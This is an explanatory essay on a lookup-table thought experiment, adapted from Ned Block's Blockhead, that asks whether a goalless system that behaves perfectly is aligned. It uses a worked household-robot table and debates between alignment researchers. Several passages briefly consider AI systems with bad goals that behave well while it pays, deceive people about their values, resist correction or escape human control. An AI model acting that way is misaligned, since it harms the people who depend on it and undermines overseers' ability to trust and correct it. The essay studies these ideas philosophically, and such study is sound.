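# The lookup-table thought experiment: can an AI without goals be aligned?

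## Block's lookup-table machine and the question it raises about alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems match what people intend. Researchers disagree about whether the thing that must match is a system's behavior or the goals behind it. The lookup-table thought experiment separates behavior from goals by describing a system that has no goals and does no reasoning. The system only finds its input in a lookup table, an enormous stored list that pairs each possible input with an output. Each output is what an ideal agent, one that reasons well and has the right goals, would do in that situation. The system therefore behaves perfectly without having any goals, which raises the question of whether it is aligned. This report calls it the "aligned table" because its outputs are taken from what an ideal agent would do, without assuming an answer to that question.

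The thought experiment adapts a machine from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a philosophy paper about intelligence that doesn't discuss AI safety. The machine holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies, and Block argued that it has no intelligence.

### The definition Block attacks

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, each in a separate room, for a fixed time such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Some later readers turned the test into a definition, so that being intelligent means passing it. "Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than someone else.

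Block spends several pages repairing this definition before he attacks it. The crude version implies that the test is infallible, which no test is. A better version replaces passing the test with having a disposition to pass it. A disposition is a fact about what a system would do in a certain situation, even if that situation never arises, so a system can have the disposition and fail the test by accident, or lack it and pass by luck.

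The judge is also a problem, because some judges might reject a thinking machine because it sounds like a machine, and others are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and returning stock phrases, and his own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Whether something thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its questioners are. Block therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone could state in purely behavioral terms which replies are sensible. He doubts that anyone can, and considers the assumption a very large concession to his opponents.

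Those opponents are behaviorists, philosophers who analyze mental states as patterns of actual and possible behavior. Once the judge is removed from their definition, intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, is a disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. This includes inputs the questioner could have typed but didn't, so the definition doesn't depend on anyone thinking up clever questions.

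Behaviorism already faced three standard objections:

- Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a desire disposes someone to do depends on that person's other mental states. People who want an ice cream cone will take one only if they recognize it as an ice cream cone and have no stronger reason to decline, so a list of behavior alone cannot capture the desire.
- Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain and never show it. One can equally imagine actors who feel none and display it flawlessly.
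- Paralyzed people can be in pain with no disposition to wince or cry out.

These objections show that the disposition is not necessary for intelligence, because a thinking machine might believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. They do not show that the disposition is insufficient, as the corresponding objections do for pain. A person can fake pain because a strong enough wish to seem in pain produces the same behavior as pain does. But it seems that no combination of mental states without intelligence could make a system answer every possible question sensibly.

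Block then fixes the remaining problem for the behaviorists by replacing dispositions with capacities. To a first approximation, a disposition is a set of conditionals of the form "if the system receives input *i*, it emits output *o*." The conditionals for a capacity also specify an internal state, as in "if the system is in state *s* and receives input *i*, it emits output *o*." In a person, the internal states would include suitable beliefs and desires, and working speech organs. In a machine, they might only be intact fuses. A thinker who is paralyzed or has decided to play dumb lacks the disposition to answer sensibly but keeps the capacity.

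Block's final target, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input. The three objections no longer apply to it, even when it is treated as a necessary condition. A strict behaviorist might complain that any mention of internal states concedes too much. Block welcomes this complaint because he wants to show that even the more generous version fails.

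### The machine

Block starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. The number of strings is vast but finite, because English has finitely many typable words. He then keeps only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense throughout. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle write them all down. Block interprets "making sense" broadly, so nonsense is a sensible reply to a request for nonsense. To sound convincing, the team would have to give the second speaker a single personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's.

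With the strings on tape, the machine works like this:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and types out its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. Every search succeeds, because the team has provided for anything the interrogator could type. The machine compares the letters typed so far with the letters on the tape, and it never works out what a sentence means or recalls a fact about the world.

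The list is wasteful because many strings share the same opening, so Block gives a second version that stores a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening sentence. Below each reply is a branch for everything the interrogator might say next, with one stored reply on each branch, and so on. To answer, the machine follows the branch that matches the latest input and types the reply stored there. This version makes no random choices, so the conversation so far completely determines the reply. The aligned table works the same way.

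By the neo-Turing Test conception, this machine is intelligent, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". On his view, the machine itself has the capacity to give sensible replies without being intelligent. His opponents cannot attribute that capacity to somebody else, as they could with a two-way radio. A radio passes each question to a person who thinks up an answer, whereas the people who wrote the machine's strings never hear the question.

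Block's argument has two premises, that the machine can respond sensibly to any input and that it is not intelligent. If both are true, then being able to respond sensibly to any input is not enough for intelligence. The machine's absurd size doesn't undermine the first premise as Block intends it, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is and needs the machine only to be logically possible. The second premise matters more. Block defends it by pointing to the extreme simplicity of the processing, and he admits that he cannot say what richer kind of processing intelligence requires. This admission weakens his argument less than one might expect. Similarly, if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a better definition.

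In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) accepts the second premise, that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. If that is right, the machine is not an example of seemingly intelligent behavior produced by the wrong inner processes, and a behaviorist can agree that it lacks intelligence without giving up behaviorism.

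To extend the machine from typed conversation to everything else people do, Block needs the possible inputs to a body to be finite in number too. His first argument for this is empirical. He imagines a surface over all of a person's sense organs that rounds off each stimulus before passing it on, turning .111… into .11. He expects that sufficiently fine rounding would make no difference to the person's mind or behavior, and only finitely many sequences of rounded stimuli could occur in a finite time.

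Block relies more on a conceptual reason. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras and send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. At a given grain, the number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences in, say, a day. If the Martians were otherwise like us, nobody would deny them intelligence because of their eyes. An intelligent being can therefore have a finite number of distinguishable stimuli, and programmers could in principle list a response to every such sequence. A robot using that list would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation, purely by lookup. The alignment version of the thought experiment depends on this extension from conversation to action, because safety researchers worry about systems that act as well as talk.

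The aligned table depends on one more of Block's refinements. A machine that only has to reply sensibly need not respond like any particular person. But the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to decide exactly what she would say at each point, and the machine would then duplicate her responses. Replacing Aunt Bertha with the ideal agent would nearly produce the aligned table.

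Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the idea of such a machine in passing in 1956, as an objection to Turing's test, and Block sketched a version in 1978. His 1981 paper was the first to analyze it thoroughly. Philosophers often call the machine Blockhead, a name he did not choose.

### Psychologism

Block uses the machine to argue for a broader view he calls psychologism, which holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave exactly alike in every actual and possible circumstance, and one might still think while the other did not. Block contrasts this with a remark by the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with an implicit grasp of the language as rightly as we credit a human being, however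 different its mechanism.

Dummett's position is appealing partly because rejecting it sounds like prejudice. Block takes this worry seriously and illustrates it with a story. Humans meet Martians who behave just as humans do. The two peoples trade, enjoy each other's movies and write for each other's journals. Their psychologists then find that the mechanisms underlying their behavior differ greatly, as if two engineers had chosen different options at every step of the design. For instance, one kind of mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language whose sentences display their logical form. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from such differences that the Martians are not intelligent.

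Psychologism does not have to make the human brain the standard for intelligence. It requires only that at least one way of producing behavior rules out intelligence, and it leaves open how many ways produce intelligence. Someone can deny that a traced picture shows any skill at drawing without believing that all skilled people draw alike. In the same way, the Martians count as intelligent and the lookup machine does not. Defended this way, however, psychologism is a purely negative thesis. It gives a reason to exclude one very simple kind of process but offers little help with the cases in between.

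### Two kinds of definition of alignment

Block could attack one popular definition of intelligence, but "alignment" has several. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) treat alignment as a relation and ask what has to stand in that relation under each definition. Under one, it is the system's behavior, so an AI is aligned "if it does that which we want it to do". Under another, it is the system's target, the state of the world that it optimizes for. A third concerns the effects of deployed systems on society but, like the first, depends on a system's outputs, along with the setting in which people use it.

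Current alignment research usually defines alignment by behavior. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, quotes a common definition that covers goals, values and behaviors. Its lead writers, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, then observe that alignment research in fact deals only with behavior, and that much of it uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". They explain that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. This explanation is about what researchers can measure, and it does not imply that goals would be irrelevant if researchers could measure them.

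OpenAI takes a similar approach. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) together with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that such operational definitions classify unauthorized or deceptive behavior as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. Großmann defines misalignment as a deviation of a system's "behavior or objectives" from what people intend, which does not settle whether misalignment is a matter of behavior or of objectives.

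The best-known definition of the other kind is from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." His model is a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant goes out to buy apples because they think H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to do what H wanted and were only mistaken about what that was. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same idea.

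Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise, partly because nobody is sure how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it would be a mistake to equate a system's motive with whatever its training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to infer that people aim to maximize it.

The two kinds of definition usually agree, since a capable system that is trying to do what people want will usually do it. But they can disagree in either direction. The assistant with the apples is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by the other, because it failed to bring what H wanted. The aligned table meets the other definition but seems not to meet Christiano's, because it does everything that people could want of it but does not appear to be trying to do anything.

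A more familiar example of good conduct without good aims is a system with misaligned objectives that behaves well for as long as doing so is useful to it, like the perfect actor. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that this possibility makes good behavior a weaker "signal of alignment" as systems grow more capable. Such a system is easy to imagine without a lookup table. Block had to invent a new machine because it is hard to conceive of anything that acts intelligent without being so.

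The table lacks good goals, but unlike the actor, it has no bad ones either. People have an obvious reason to distrust the actor, since it may stop behaving well once good behavior no longer serves its goals. That reason doesn't apply to the table, because every row is already right. If the table still isn't aligned, the reason can't be that it might misbehave later.

### Goals as evidence and goals as part of alignment

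A doctor may take a patient's fever as evidence of an infection. But heatstroke can raise the temperature without any infection, and some infections cause no fever, so a doctor with a fully reliable test for infection doesn't need to take the patient's temperature. The infection itself is indispensable because it is what the illness consists of, so a patient without one does not have an infectious disease, even with a high temperature.

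Goals might matter to alignment in either way. They have an *epistemic role* if they matter only as evidence of how a system will behave, and a *constitutive role* if having the right goals is part of being aligned. In the medical comparison, if the role is epistemic, a system's goals are like the fever and its conduct across all possible situations is like the infection. The comparison is imperfect here, because a fever is easy to observe and goals are hidden. If the role is constitutive, the goals are like the infection, and good conduct is a sign of them.

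To tell the roles apart, imagine someone who already knows what a system would do in every possible situation. If goals have only an epistemic role, this person already knows whether the system is aligned, just as the doctor with the perfect test doesn't need the thermometer to detect infection. But if goals have a constitutive role, the person still has to find out why the system does what it does.

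Nobody is in that position with a real AI system, which is why much writing about alignment fits both readings. When behavior is described as a weak signal of alignment, this could mean a weak signal of the right goals or of good conduct in situations no one has tried yet. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats motivations as central to the safety problem and testing as the main difficulty. Relying on an AI's motivations means giving it options that could let it escape human control and counting on it to reject them, and no one can safely check beforehand that it will. This is a strong practical reason to care about motivations, but it would no longer apply if we somehow knew in advance what the AI would do with every option.

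Read literally, Christiano's definition makes having goals part of what alignment is, because it defines alignment as trying to do what H wants. But the definition is less decisive than that reading suggests, because he offers it mainly to separate one urgent research problem from others and grants that a broader definition would also be defensible.

The two roles are easy to confuse when we don't know how an AI would act in every situation. With the aligned table we do know, because we stipulate that it acts rightly in all of them, and it has no goals. If the table is still aligned, then having the right goals cannot be part of what alignment is. If it is not, alignment requires something besides right conduct, most obviously the right goals.

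## How the aligned table is built, with a small worked example

Someone would build the aligned table by running the ideal agent on every possible input history and recording each response. An input history is everything a system has received up to the moment it must respond. The builder would then delete the agent, leaving only the table and a simple program that finds the right row.

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes the same procedure for agents in general. In principle, one could try every sequence of inputs on an agent and record what it does after each. The record would give the agent's policy, the complete rule for what it does after each input history. Russell and Norvig distinguish this rule, which is a mathematical object, from the program that carries it out. Very different programs can carry out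 the same policy, so the aligned table can keep the ideal agent's policy while replacing its program.

### A household robot

The example is a household robot that runs for five steps. At each step it receives one of four inputs: nothing, a harmless request, a harmful request or a stop order. It then takes one of three actions: wait, help or refuse.

Suppose the ideal agent, having thought about what the people in the house want, would behave like this:

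- After an ordinary request it helps. Chores take two steps, so it finishes the job at the next step when nobody says anything. A new request replaces an unfinished one.
- It refuses a harmful request, but it doesn't forget a chore it had already started.
- After a stop order it waits, and it drops any unfinished chore.
- When nobody says anything and no chore is unfinished, it waits.

The table has one row for each input history: 4 of one step, 16 of two steps, 64 of three, 256 of four and 1,024 of five. That makes 1,364 rows, about three quarters of them for the last step. In general, with *n* possible inputs and *T* steps, the number of rows is *n* + *n*² + … + *n*^*T*. The builder can fill every row by running a fresh copy of the agent on each of the 1,024 five-step histories, because each run also passes through a history of every shorter length.

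Each row could hold any of three actions, so 3^1,364 different tables are possible, or about 10^651. If the ideal agent always does the same thing after the same history, exactly one of these tables matches it in every row. Here are a few of that table's rows, along with the agent's reasons, which are not part of the table.

| Input history | Stored action | The ideal agent's reason (not stored) |
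| --- | --- | --- |
| request | help | Someone wants the chore done |
| harmful request | refuse | Helping would hurt someone |
| request, nothing | help | The chore is half finished |
| request, nothing, nothing | wait | The chore is finished |
| request, stop order, nothing | wait | Someone called the chore off |
| request, harmful request, nothing | help | The original chore still needs finishing |
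| stop order, request | help | The new request lifts the stop order |

### Why each row covers a whole history

Four of the histories above have more than one step and end in "nothing", but the right action is to help after two of them and to wait after the other two. A table that paired only the current input with an action would have four rows and would give the same action after all of these histories, so none of the 81 possible tables of this kind matches the ideal agent.

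Russell and Norvig describe an insect with roughly this problem. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, checks inside, then comes out and drags the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times. A table with an entry for each whole history could list a different action for the second interruption, or the fortieth.

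The machine needs some memory to use such a table. Only the latest input arrives at each step, so the program adds it to a running record and looks up the whole record. If the builder arranges the rows as a tree, as in the second version of Block's machine, the program can keep its place in the tree instead.

The table could be much smaller if the program stored a summary instead of the full history. The household robot only needs to track whether a chore is unfinished. There are two possible answers and four possible inputs, so eight rows would be enough if each row also specified how to update the summary. This small table would also work for any length of time. But the summary would include a marker for an unfinished chore, and that marker would help cause the robot to finish the chore. Such a marker begins to look like an internal goal, a state inside a system that represents an outcome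 and helps cause the system to choose actions that bring it about. Storing the full history avoids this complication because the record contains only what has happened.

### How the agent and the table reach the same action

Suppose someone asks the robot to wash the dishes, orders it to stop, and then says nothing. The ideal agent remembers both messages. It considers why the person said stop, predicts what would happen if it picked up the plates again, weighs that against the benefit of clean dishes, and decides to wait. The machine with the table has no part that represents the dishes or the person. It adds "nothing" to its record, finds the row for "request, stop order, nothing", and outputs "wait".

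The two systems also differ in what it takes to change them. Imagine an agent that cares a little too much about finishing chores. It waits when someone orders it to stop, but it keeps the chore in mind and resumes as soon as the house goes quiet. Because the agent's responses all come from its goals, this one difference changes its response to 43 of the 1,364 histories: one that is three steps long, seven that are four steps long and 35 that are five steps long. The table's rows fit together, but changing one has no effect on the others, so someone would have to rewrite 43 rows separately to make the table behave the same way.

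Rohin Shah uses a similar pair of systems in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One tic-tac-toe player works out the best move from the rules with the minimax algorithm, which assumes that the opponent will also play as well as possible. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every state of the game. They make the same moves, but intuitively only the first is driven by a goal. Shah's example is about what makes a system goal-directed, not whether it is aligned.

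It is also not completely clear what counts as a lookup table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post about how much a system's behavior reveals about its structure, includes even compressed tables, because one can still point to the entry for each input, which isn't possible with a program that computes its answers. A reader objected that there is a spectrum between the two, and the author agreed that hybrids exist. The eight-row robot is a hybrid, since it first reduces the history to a summary and then looks that summary up. The aligned table is at the lookup-table end of the spectrum, with an entry for every history.

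### Where the right rows come from

Someone who filled in the robot's 1,364 rows at random would have about one chance in 10^651 of producing the aligned table. The table's good behavior therefore needs an explanation, which in this construction is the ideal agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* (GLUT stands for "Giant Lookup Table") makes this point about a table that reproduces everything a human brain would do, including writing philosophy papers about consciousness. Yudkowsky argues that if someone computed the rows from a model of a conscious brain, the papers still come from a conscious mind, much as the voice from a cellphone comes from the caller. He also notes a disturbing side effect, which is that computing the rows would mean running the mind through every possible sequence of inputs, most of them chaotic.

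Yudkowsky does not conclude that the table itself is conscious, and he thinks the right table would not be conscious if someone drew it from an enormous bin by chance. Block similarly holds that his conversation machine would still be unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be no richer. The aligned table can be treated the same way. Its origin explains why its rows are right, but an identical table produced by accident would behave identically and raise the same question about alignment.

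### Random choices

So far the ideal agent has always done the same thing after the same history. Suppose instead that it has two equally good ways to spend quiet steps. It can tidy up without being asked, which counts as helping, or it can stay out of the way. It flips a coin at the start and then sticks to the result, because people dislike a robot that keeps changing its habits.

If the builder records a single run for each row, the rows may be inconsistent. The agent might tidy in the run for "nothing" and wait in the run for "nothing, nothing", which would give a robot that starts tidying and then stops. Russell and Norvig suggest trying each sequence many times and recording how often each action occurs. For this agent, both rows would then be "help with probability 1/2, wait with probability 1/2". But a machine that drew a fresh action from each row would switch habits half the time,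 which the ideal agent never does.

The solution is to include the system's own earlier actions in the history. The row for "nothing, helped, nothing" then gives helping a probability of 1, and the row for "nothing, waited, nothing" gives waiting a probability of 1. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) likewise defines an agent as a set of probabilities for its next action given all its past inputs and actions. Block's first machine also included its own earlier replies in what it looked up.

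Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, prove that this always works for a choice that an agent makes once and then keeps to. Suppose the agent picks plan *i* with probability *w*ᵢ. Let *P*ᵢ(*h*) be the probability that plan *i* would produce the actions in history *h*, given the inputs in *h*. The table should then give action *a* the probability

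Σ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*h* followed by *a*) / Σ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*h*).

For the tidying robot after "nothing, helped, nothing", the plan to tidy contributes 1/2 to both the numerator and the denominator, and the plan to stay out of the way contributes 0 to both. The probability of helping is therefore 1. The earlier action shows how the coin landed, so the table doesn't have to store the coin flip separately.

The formula divides by zero when neither plan could have produced the history, as with "nothing, refused, nothing". Alexander and colleagues still require an entry for such histories and give every action the same probability. That is harmless for their proofs but a poor rule for an aligned table, since the robot might respond to a malfunction by acting at random. The builder should instead ask what the ideal agent would do if it found that it had just refused for no reason.

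Including past actions makes the table much larger. Each earlier step can now go 12 ways, one for each combination of an input and an action, so five steps need 90,484 rows instead of 1,364. From here on, the ideal agent makes no random choices, so the smaller table is enough.

### The time horizon

A sixth step would add 4,096 rows, for a total of 5,460. With no limit on the number of steps, the table would be infinite, so the builder has to choose a horizon, beyond which the machine has no stored action. Matching the ideal agent in every possible situation therefore means matching it after every input history that fits within the horizon.

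The ideal agent should not know about this cutoff while the builder records its responses. An agent that expected everything to end after step five would have little reason to start a two-step chore at step five, and the builder would record that reluctance in the table. If the agent doesn't know about the cutoff, the builder can lengthen the table by adding rows without changing the existing ones.

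The table only has to match the ideal agent until the end of the robot's working life, even if the agent could carry on past that horizon. Block faced the same objection about his conversation machine, that a person could keep talking after its table ran out. He replied that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. For a test of any given length, programmers could in principle build a long enough table. He grants that people might be able to continue forever under some idealization, for instance with unlimited memory and no boredom. But describing that idealization requires distinguishing memory from motivation and from the mechanisms that process language. These are facts about what goes on inside a person, and a behaviorist cannot appeal to them.

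### Four claims that cannot all be true

The aligned table turns a general disagreement about alignment into a conflict between four specific claims:

1. A system is aligned only if it has the right internal goals.
2. The table has no internal goals.
3. The table matches the ideal agent in every possible situation.
4. Whatever matches the ideal agent in every possible situation is aligned.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply that the table is not aligned, while claims 3 and 4 together imply that it is. So at least one of the four must be false, assuming that "aligned" means the same thing throughout. Any three of them are consistent, so giving up one is enough.

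All four have some support. The first fits Christiano's definition of an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The second seems to follow from how the machine works, since its rows list actions and nothing in it represents an outcome. The third is true by construction, at least within the horizon.

Claim 4 is plausible because it applies only to systems that get every row right. This is a stricter standard than the one in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which calls a system "practically aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned behavior on any input it will in fact receive. The household robot uses only five rows in one run, so it could meet Carlsmith's standard for that run even if the other 1,359 rows were terrible. Russell and Norvig similarly define a rational agent as one whose table has the correct action in every entry.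 However, many people will dislike that claim 4 also counts a perfect pretender as aligned, meaning a system with bad goals whose behavior matches the ideal agent's in every possible situation.

The *behavioral view* rejects claim 1. It holds that a system is aligned if its actual and possible behavior is right, whatever produces that behavior, so the table is aligned without having goals. *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025), a blog post, leans toward this view, proposing that researchers study an AI's learned reward functions and behavior instead of asking whether it "truly cares" about human values. The post makes an exception for deceptive AIs, but this doesn't apply to the table, which has no values to hide.

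The *motivational view* rejects claim 4. It holds that a system is aligned only if the right internal goals produce its behavior, so the table isn't aligned even though it behaves perfectly. This is the closest parallel to Block's verdict on his own machine. But someone can agree with Block about intelligence and still reject the motivational view, because intelligence might depend on how a system works inside even if alignment depends only on what the system does.

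Someone who thinks the table is aligned but wants to keep claim 1 can give up claim 2 and say that the table has goals. Whether this is reasonable depends on what a goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioral approaches to goals from mechanistic ones, which look for goals in a system's internal workings. If behavior alone determines a system's goals, the table must have the same goals as the ideal agent, because the two behave alike. But the table seems to have no goals if a goal has to be a state that causes the behavior, because a single stored entry causes each action.

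One can also give up claim 3 by arguing that no table could match an ideal agent everywhere. This is hard to argue for every agent, since the household robot's table has only 1,364 rows and would fit easily on any computer. The objection has to be about agents that face the real world.

The last option is to deny that the four claims conflict. If "aligned" means "having the right goals" in claim 1 and "behaving rightly" in claim 4, both claims can be true, because the table is aligned in the second sense but not the first. Carlsmith allows for more than one sense in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, where he defines solving the problem without assuming that AI systems share human values. Anyone who takes this option still has to say which property people should want in an AI system, and for what purpose.

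## The view that the table is aligned because its behavior is right

People want AI systems to be aligned mostly because of what an unaligned system might do to them. On the behavioral view, two systems that would do the same things in every possible situation should therefore be equally aligned, even if one thinks about people's welfare and the other only looks up rows in a table.

### A difference that could never show

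Suppose two neighboring families each receive a household robot. One robot contains the ideal agent and the other contains the aligned table, but nobody knows which is which. Whichever of the 1,024 five-step histories the families try, both robots will do the same chores, refuse the same requests and obey the same orders to stop, so swapping the robots would make no difference to either family.

This gives the behavioral view its main argument:

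1. Alignment matters because of what a system does to people and the world around it.
2. The ideal agent and the table would do the same thing after every possible input history.
3. So replacing one with the other could never help or harm anyone.
4. Whether a system is aligned cannot depend on a difference that could never help or harm anyone.
5. So if the ideal agent is aligned, the table is aligned too.

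The argument doesn't apply to systems that have merely behaved alike so far. They might respond differently to the next input, and knowing their goals could help someone predict how. On this view, a system's goals matter only because they help with such predictions.

Step 2 is true by construction for every input, but machines can also break. A fault in one row of the table would change one response, whereas a small fault in the ideal agent's goals could change dozens. The families might well care about that difference. A defender of the behavioral view can reply that this is still a difference in how the systems would behave, counting a wider range of circumstances. That seems right, but it means the table matches the agent only while both machines are intact.

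The argument also leaves out effects on the system itself. If the ideal agent enjoys its work or suffers from it, and the table does neither, then swapping them does help or harm someone. The simplest fix is to count only effects on others, since alignment does not depend on how well a system's own life goes.

Step 4 is the most controversial. Anyone who thinks a perfect pretender is misaligned has to reject it, because the pretender's bad goals never affect anyone either.

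Some safety research already uses a standard of this kind. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an AI's motivations only need to "add up, in practice, to safe behavior on any dangerous inputs" that the AI receives, meaning inputs that give it a chance to go rogue. Motivations very unlike a person's could meet this standard, and by itself it wouldn't exclude a system that had none. The essay acknowledges that some familiar worries remain, such as an AI with long-term aims finding a harmful plan that its other scruples don't rule out. But this worry is about what the AI would do, so it fits the behavioral view.

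### Shimi, Ngo and the analogy with anger

In 2020 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi made a similar argument about goal-directedness, the property of pursuing a goal. He wanted to know whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed and whether it would be safer if it were less so. For these questions, the concept is useful because it helps predict how safe a system will be and how well it will compete with other systems. Shimi thought that safety and competitiveness depend only on behavior, and he inferred that goal-directedness should too. Otherwise two equally safe and competitive systems could differ in goal-directedness, which would make it a poor predictor. He accepted that two systems that always behave alike are therefore equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a homunculus, a little person who runs the machine from inside.

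Shimi still wanted researchers to look inside a system. He distinguished defining goal-directedness from finding out how much of it a system has. The definition can assume complete knowledge of what the system would do in every environment. Nobody has that knowledge, so in practice researchers have to work from the system's internal structure, such as its source code.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that goal-directedness might be like anger. Knowing whether people are angry helps us judge whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one might be tired and go to bed instead of starting a fight. Ngo also expected a behavioral definition of anger to miss important parts of it, since angry people often fantasize about punching someone and people can act angry when they aren't.

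Another commenter pointed out that goals cause behavior. Even if a system's behavior alone determines how dangerous it is, it doesn't follow that the causes of that behavior are also behavior. Whether a ball breaks a window may depend only on how it hits the glass, but the thrower's intentions, which aren't facts about the ball, can still help us predict the damage.

Shimi replied that if he only wants to know whether someone will punch him, it doesn't matter whether the person is really angry or just pretending, as long as they would act exactly the same. He stressed that this holds only if he knows how the person would behave in all situations at all times, which he called completely impossible. He agreed that without that knowledge, the only practical approach is to look at what goes on inside.

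Ngo doubted that such an extreme case should shape the concept. He couldn't see how two generally intelligent systems could behave identically without doing basically the same thinking, unless one was an infinite lookup table. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket builder that the builder needs a new concept of length because an engine and a door handle have the same length at the speed of light. But relativity changed physicists' account of what length is, even though most engineers can ignore it. Similarly, we might learn something about what alignment is from the aligned table, even if it doesn't help anyone build a safer system.

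Ngo used AlphaGo to show why internal workings matter in practice. AlphaGo plays the board game Go by searching through many possible continuations. One of its components, the value network, also plays well without any search. It would be hard to tell the two apart by watching them play, but knowing which one searches helps predict what each will do in positions nobody has seen it play.

After thinking about the anger example, Shimi conceded that his original argument probably fails, but he kept its conclusion because he still wanted to assign the same goal-directedness to any two systems with the same behavior. About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he described many of his earlier ideas as confused and made a more modest claim. He argued that people who discuss goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviors, including the ways a system might resist correction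 and cause a catastrophe. Even a definition based on internal structure would have to pick out structures that produce this range, so he thought a clearer description of the behaviors would help either way.

Shimi also denied being a behaviorist. Like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he was willing to attribute beliefs and desires to a system based on its behavior and circumstances, and he repeated that checking for goal-directedness probably requires looking inside the system. He thought he might be wrong if nobody could formally describe the relevant range of behaviors. A reader asked about a system that could adopt any behavior for a while to deceive people. Shimi answered that such a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, though he was not sure anyone could detect the deception before then.

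The anger example does more damage to Shimi's original argument than to the behavioral view of alignment. Shimi inferred that because safety depends only on behavior, a predictor of safety must also depend only on behavior, and the example shows that this doesn't follow. The behavioral view doesn't rely on this inference, because it treats alignment as good conduct itself and not as a predictor of it. Its defenders can agree with Ngo that goals are internal states like anger, and add that goals matter to alignment only in the way anger matters to safety. They then reject claim 1, that alignment requires the right internal goals, and keep claim 2, that the table has none. Shimi reaches a different conclusion, on which the table is exactly as goal-directed as the ideal agent.

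This defense works only if "aligned" describes behavior. If it is more like "angry", which describes an inner state that people care about partly because it predicts behavior, Ngo's objection applies to alignment too. Christiano's definition fits this second reading, because it defines alignment as trying to do what someone wants, which is different from doing it.

The behavioral view has the advantage that nobody needs to find a system's goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* identifies problems both with inferring goals from behavior and with looking for them inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods for finding something like beliefs, desires or intentions inside language models are too fragile, and that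 this research needs a firmer grounding in behavior. These are good reasons to be cautious about claims that a system has the right goals, but weaker reasons to leave goals out of the definition of alignment, since a property can matter even if it is hard to measure. Behavior across every possible situation is also hard to measure.

### Ethical behaviorism

A related debate concerns moral status, which a being has if there are ethical limits on how others may treat it. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, John Danaher defends what he calls ethical behaviorism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people agree has moral status, people should give the robot the same status.

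In one of Danaher's examples, a person learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien from Andromeda with a silicon-based biology. The spouse is as loving as ever, and Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to stop treating them as someone who matters. He applies the same reasoning to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that look and act like people but have no conscious experience. He thinks we should treat a zombie like anyone else, because we could judge whether it has experiences only from outward signs, and those are the same as everyone's.

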